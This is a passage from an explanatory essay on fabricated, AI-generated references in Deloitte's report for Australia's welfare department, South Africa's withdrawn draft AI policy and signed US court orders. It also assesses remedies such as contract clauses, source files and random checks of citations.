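Conferences can make careless replacement harder without waiting for the results. On the submission form, they could ask authors who replace a flagged reference for the page and passage that support the claim. A reviewer could check that in a minute or two, at least when the text is freely available. Spinellis would go further and have conferences require fewer references, limited to those that a claim needs. He also proposes embedding official DOI records in each paper so that a program can verify them instantly, but he recognises that this can't show whether a source supports the claim. A shorter list would leave reviewers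 more time to check for that support, and authors would have less reason to pad the list with papers they haven't read.

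## Responsibility for sources in government reports and official decisions

A conference can send a paper with a false reference back to its authors, but a government report often has no authors who are responsible for it in the same way. Consultants or junior officials draft it, senior officials edit it, and a minister or cabinet approves it. The official who accepts a consultant's report confirms that the firm did the work it was hired to do, and the minister endorses the policy. Neither claims to have opened the cited sources, and both can reasonably assume that someone else did. Court orders can go through a similar process, because a clerk or one side's lawyer often drafts what the judge signs.

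### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025, and the department published it that month.

An official had looked at the footnotes before publication. Her email of 1 July, in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025), lists three links that led to missing pages, several others with stray spaces and a few problems with page numbers. She called all of these formatting issues. But the invented works were books and articles cited without links, so clicking links could not have exposed them.

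Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed one of the false references in Deloitte's report. It cited a book, supposedly by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, that he had never heard of and that was outside her field. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) quotes him as saying the book was either a hallucination or "the world's best kept secret". A reporter raised the false references with the department and Deloitte on 22 August.

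*Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) lists the errors that Deloitte later removed. The report had a dozen citations to two nonexistent works attributed to Crawford and two citations to a nonexistent paper attributed to Björn Regnell, a Swedish professor. It also contained a false quotation from *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on "robodebt", the government's earlier scheme of automated welfare debts. Deloitte had misspelled the judge's name and cited two nonexistent paragraphs, 25 and 26, of a court order.

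Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, included in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025). The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use an AI tool to analyse the system's code. Shortly before delivery, Deloitte's staff also used AI to shorten a summary of *Amato* and to "complete and format citations". They gave the model their source list, the draft citations and a style guide. The error in the Latham & Watkins filing also arose when an AI formatted a citation.

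The letter describes a review that corrected some of the AI's errors but missed others. Six weeks later, in an apology to the employment department, Deloitte (2025) wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". If reviewers checked carefully and still missed errors, they need a better method, but if they skipped the check, someone has to be able to hold back the report.

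Deloitte was also slow to tell its client about the AI. Its proposed press statement said only that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". Deloitte then told the finance department that the employment department knew the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that Deloitte had never mentioned AI as the cause, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (2025).

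The revised report, published on 3 October, discloses AI use. But Deloitte's covering letter describes only one addition to the methodology, about the agreed tool for analysing code. The letter doesn't mention any disclosure of the AI that formatted the citations and caused the errors.

Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11 (US$63,000 by CFO Dive's conversion), or about 22% of the contract's value. The US$290,000 in some headlines is the value of the whole contract, not the refund.

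### New references for old claims

On the day of the reporter's enquiry, Deloitte sent the employment department a list of "corrected" references for the four works in question.

| Reference in the report | Deloitte's replacement |
|---|---|
| A 2021 book by Crawford on the welfare state, cited in six footnotes with various page numbers | A chapter by Crawford and two others on laws and machines, without page numbers |
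| A 2021 book by Crawford on administrative discretion | A 2020 book on executive power that she co-edited |
| A 2012 article by Carolyn Adams on the social security system | Her 2014 article on the information commissioner's office, plus an article on regulation by two other people |
| A 2024 article by Terry Carney on automating compliance | His article in the same issue of the same journal, under its real title |

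The Carney reference looks like a formatting error, but the Adams reference doesn't, because its replacement has a different subject, journal and year. Deloitte also introduced the replacement with "Cf", which lawyers use for a source that supports a point only by comparison, and added a second source. For the book on administrative discretion, the department's checker thought Deloitte had meant Crawford's 2017 book on the Constitution, but Deloitte chose a different book.

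This is what we would expect to see if the sources were found after the text was written, although the list can't prove that nobody had read the replacements before drafting. Rudge made a similar charge about the revised report. SightsIn Plus' *Deloitte to Refund Australian Government Over AI Errors* reports that he thought the original claims had no solid evidence behind them.

Deloitte stood by its findings. A note in its *Statement of Assurance* (2025), a companion to the report, says the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content". The department agreed and kept all the recommendations.

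That reply is believable for the findings about software defects, which depended on the code, internal documents and interviews. It is less believable for the legal argument, since Deloitte had to rewrite its summary of *Amato*. The original version of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Statement of Assurance* also lists a review of academic literature among the project's methods and cites Crawford's nonexistent book as an example.

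Carney's article is real, but correcting its title did not settle whether it supports the report. The reporter said in an enquiry that Deloitte had used the article to justify a modular computer system, although Carney argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic in nature" and argued that modular software would leave more room for individual circumstances.

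Rudge went further and said nobody could trust the recommendations because AI had done the core analysis. The false references don't prove that, because the department had assessed and approved the tool for analysing code, and the errors came from other uses of AI.

After the errors became public, the employment department checked the report's 141 footnotes itself and marked more than 40 entries for review. Some cited works that the department could not find, and others had a wrong date or a misspelled name. The department's spreadsheet has columns for whether a reference is accurate and where to find it, but none for whether the source supports the report's claim. Two entries for an ombudsman's report carry a note that its number should be 2 rather than 3, but two others with the same mistake are marked "Accurate".

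Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review of the firm's corrections, but the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records a further corrected version on 3 February 2026.

The partner responsible was leaving Deloitte by December 2025, according to an Australian Financial Review article reposted in Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). The finance department had written to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about the firm's work, and was still investigating whether the firm had breached the government's supplier code of conduct. A finance official had told senators in October that the department learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over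 AI report bungle* (2025).

Deloitte faced similar complaints in Canada over a report for Newfoundland and Labrador that cost nearly C$1.6 million. A retired professor named as a co-author of one cited article said the article did not exist. The province began a review of AI use in procurement, according to Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors*. The federal government kept its own contract with Deloitte and said all its contracts set conditions on AI use.

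### South Africa's withdrawn AI policy

On 10 April 2026, South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment. The Cabinet and President Cyril Ramaphosa had already approved it, according to iAfrica. Two weeks after publication, an organisation called Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems in the draft. The next day, News24 reported that at least six of the draft's 67 sources were fictitious.

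Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April in a statement on X, which Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of It All* (2026) reproduces in part. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that he thought the most likely explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included "without proper verification".

Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* describes what officials told a parliamentary committee on 26 May. The department had suspended two officials, who had acknowledged that ChatGPT was used to edit the draft. Nobody had disclosed this at the time. Director-general Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani traced the references to a document from Chile, which officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. She would not confirm that the false references had been in that document, because the investigation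 was continuing.

Which account is right matters for disciplinary action but makes little difference to prevention. An official needs to open the source whether the reference came from a foreign government's document or a chatbot.

Malatsi was troubled that nobody had disclosed the use of AI, but he also criticised institutions that rely on such disclosures instead of building systems to check what staff submit. The criticism of institutions is more useful, because writers elsewhere rarely disclose AI use. When committee members asked whether two officials could be solely to blame for a document that so many people had handled, he accepted that there was "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge".

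The department has since appointed seven unpaid outside experts to review the policy, including its evidence and references, while officials continue to write it. It also plans internal rules on disclosing AI use and checking the results. In May, the department expected to finish the disciplinary process within 60 days, take a new draft to Cabinet in November and December, and publish it in January 2027.

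A panel that has to examine the references is an improvement on the earlier process. But its seven members are senior people with other jobs, and each may assume that another has looked up a given source. The chair would be wise to assign each reference to a named member.

South Africa's Department of Home Affairs had a similar failure at about the same time. News24 found more than 100 fabricated references in the department's white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees, which the Cabinet had also approved. These appeared only in a separate reference list, so someone reading the text closely would have had no reason to look them up.

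Home Affairs responded more broadly than the communications department. According to a second iAfrica report, it suspended two senior officials, hired one law firm to run the disciplinary process, and hired another to review every policy document since 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out. The review could find false sources that no journalist has noticed, but it will be much less useful if the lawyers only confirm that each source exists.

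In May 2025, reporters found that the White House's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health cited studies that did not exist. The White House blamed formatting problems and posted a corrected version.

### Orders that judges signed

In *Payne v. State*, a prosecutor's false citations ended up in a judge's order. Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder, asked a court in Clayton County, Georgia, for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI to draft her briefs opposing the request and a proposed order denying it. American trial judges often invite lawyers to submit proposed orders. The judge issued this one in September 2025.

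The order contained at least nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the text, according to the Georgia Supreme Court's opinion in *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026). Leslie admitted she had not verified the AI's citations. She identified twelve more bad citations in her trial briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her brief on appeal.

When the justices first asked about the order, Leslie said that it had been revised after she prepared it. Her draft was 37 pages long and the final order was 33, according to Law & Crime. If the judge or the judge's staff did shorten it, they read it closely enough to cut four pages but left in the false citations. Editors at CNET similarly revised AI-drafted articles without finding all the errors.

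In May 2026 the Supreme Court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and admonished her office. Two justices objected to admonishing the office because the district attorney had apologised, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies. The court also threw out the order and told the trial court to write another without using a draft from either side's lawyers. That instruction addresses the cause of the failure, but it applies only to Payne's case. The court only encouraged other trial judges to review proposed orders carefully, and its opinion imposed no penalty on the judge who had issued the original order.

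Two federal judges withdrew flawed decisions in the summer of 2025. In a New Jersey securities case, Judge Julien Neals withdrew an opinion that contained false quotations and, according to Senator Grassley's letter to him (2025), misstated the outcomes of cases. MeriTalk reports that in Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate replaced an order that named people who were not parties to the case, misquoted a statute and referred to declarations by four people unconnected to the case.

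Both judges blamed the early release of an unchecked draft. Neals (2025) wrote that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of both the judge's chambers and the school. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Each said the draft "should have never been docketed", meaning entered in the court's official record. Both chambers normally put opinions through several levels of review, but nothing had prevented these two drafts from being docketed without it.

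Neals wrote down his ban on using AI for research and drafting. He also strengthened his review process but did not say how. The intern had already broken the unwritten ban, so putting it in writing is a modest change.

Wingate's changes are more specific. A second law clerk must independently review every draft before he sees it, and staff must attach a printout of every cited case to the final draft. The printouts would expose an invented case and make it easy for the judge to look up a quotation. But they would not have caught the main errors in his own order, which concerned the parties, the statute and the declarations. To catch those, the second clerk would also have to check the draft against the case file and the statute.

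The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that interim guidance sent to all judges and staff in July 2025 recommends independently verifying everything an AI produces. The guidance leaves the method to each judge. The office does not keep a national count of incidents involving AI in court filings.

### Which remedies make someone open the sources

The Australian government has done the most to change its contracts. It published model clauses on AI on 17 March 2025, three months after Deloitte signed its contract, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327*. The finance department has since updated the templates for its consulting panels, the lists of approved firms from which agencies hire. An agency must now either consent to a supplier's use of AI or refuse it. If it consents, the supplier must use only approved tools, run quality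 checks on their output and keep detailed records, according to the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/174*.

These templates could affect a lot of work. Deloitte's contract came through the management advisory panel, which most central government bodies must use, according to the Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel* (2026) guide. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* reports that the government also planned clauses making suppliers fully responsible for their work, whether or not they use AI.

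Under the new templates, Deloitte would have needed approval for the AI that formatted its citations. The records would also have shown much sooner what had gone wrong. But the summary of the clauses doesn't define a quality check, and Deloitte says it did review the AI's output. A supplier could comply with a loose reading of the clause by having someone read the draft.

| Remedy | Example | Does it make someone open the sources? |
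|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses on AI | Australia's consulting panels | Not expressly, though suppliers must check AI output |
| Refund | Deloitte's final instalment | No |
| Ban on AI | Judge Neals's chambers | No |
| Disclosure inside government | South Africa's planned rules | No, but the plans also include validation |
| Outside panel | South Africa's AI policy | Probably, since the panel must assess the references |
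| Printed cases and a second clerk | Judge Wingate's chambers | Somebody must obtain every cited case |

A refund makes the supplier pay something for its mistake, but only after someone has found the errors. Here, an academic found them without being paid to look. Official reporting might not reveal a breach. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) brief says that three reports to the Senate recorded no breaches of the supplier code, but those reports cover only consultancy contracts worth A$2 million or more, and Deloitte's was worth less than a quarter of that.

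A department could make better use of the final payment by withholding it until the supplier hands over a source file. Like the citation table a law firm could keep, the file would quote the supporting words for each footnote and name the person who checked it. The employment department made about half of such a file for Deloitte's report, but only after publication and without the supporting words.

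Checking the footnotes would cost little compared with the price of the report. If each footnote takes ten minutes, which is only a guess, 141 footnotes need about 24 hours. At A$300 an hour, that comes to roughly A$7,000, or less than 2% of Deloitte's contract. If the checker can't find support for a claim, someone has to rewrite it, which could take much longer.

Publishing the file with the report would help outsiders check the sources. Outsiders found the errors in both the Deloitte report and South Africa's AI policy. Rudge happened to know Crawford's work, but a reader without such knowledge could search the file for rows with no supporting text. Copyright would limit the published version to short extracts, and it would have to leave out confidential interviews, which an official with access to the records would need to check. In its review of the Deloitte report, the employment department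 marked interview records as "Accurate" with only a note that they were on file and not public.

Staff can check a random sample of sources when ministers and judges can't open every one. An adviser who looked up 20 randomly chosen references from the 67 in South Africa's AI policy would have had an 89% chance of picking at least one of the six known fakes. By one count, 26 of the 492 footnotes in a report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were wrong, so a random sample of 20 would have had about a 67% chance of including at least one of them. The adviser should also read the sentence that cites each source, because looking up the source alone wouldn't catch a replacement like the Adams article.
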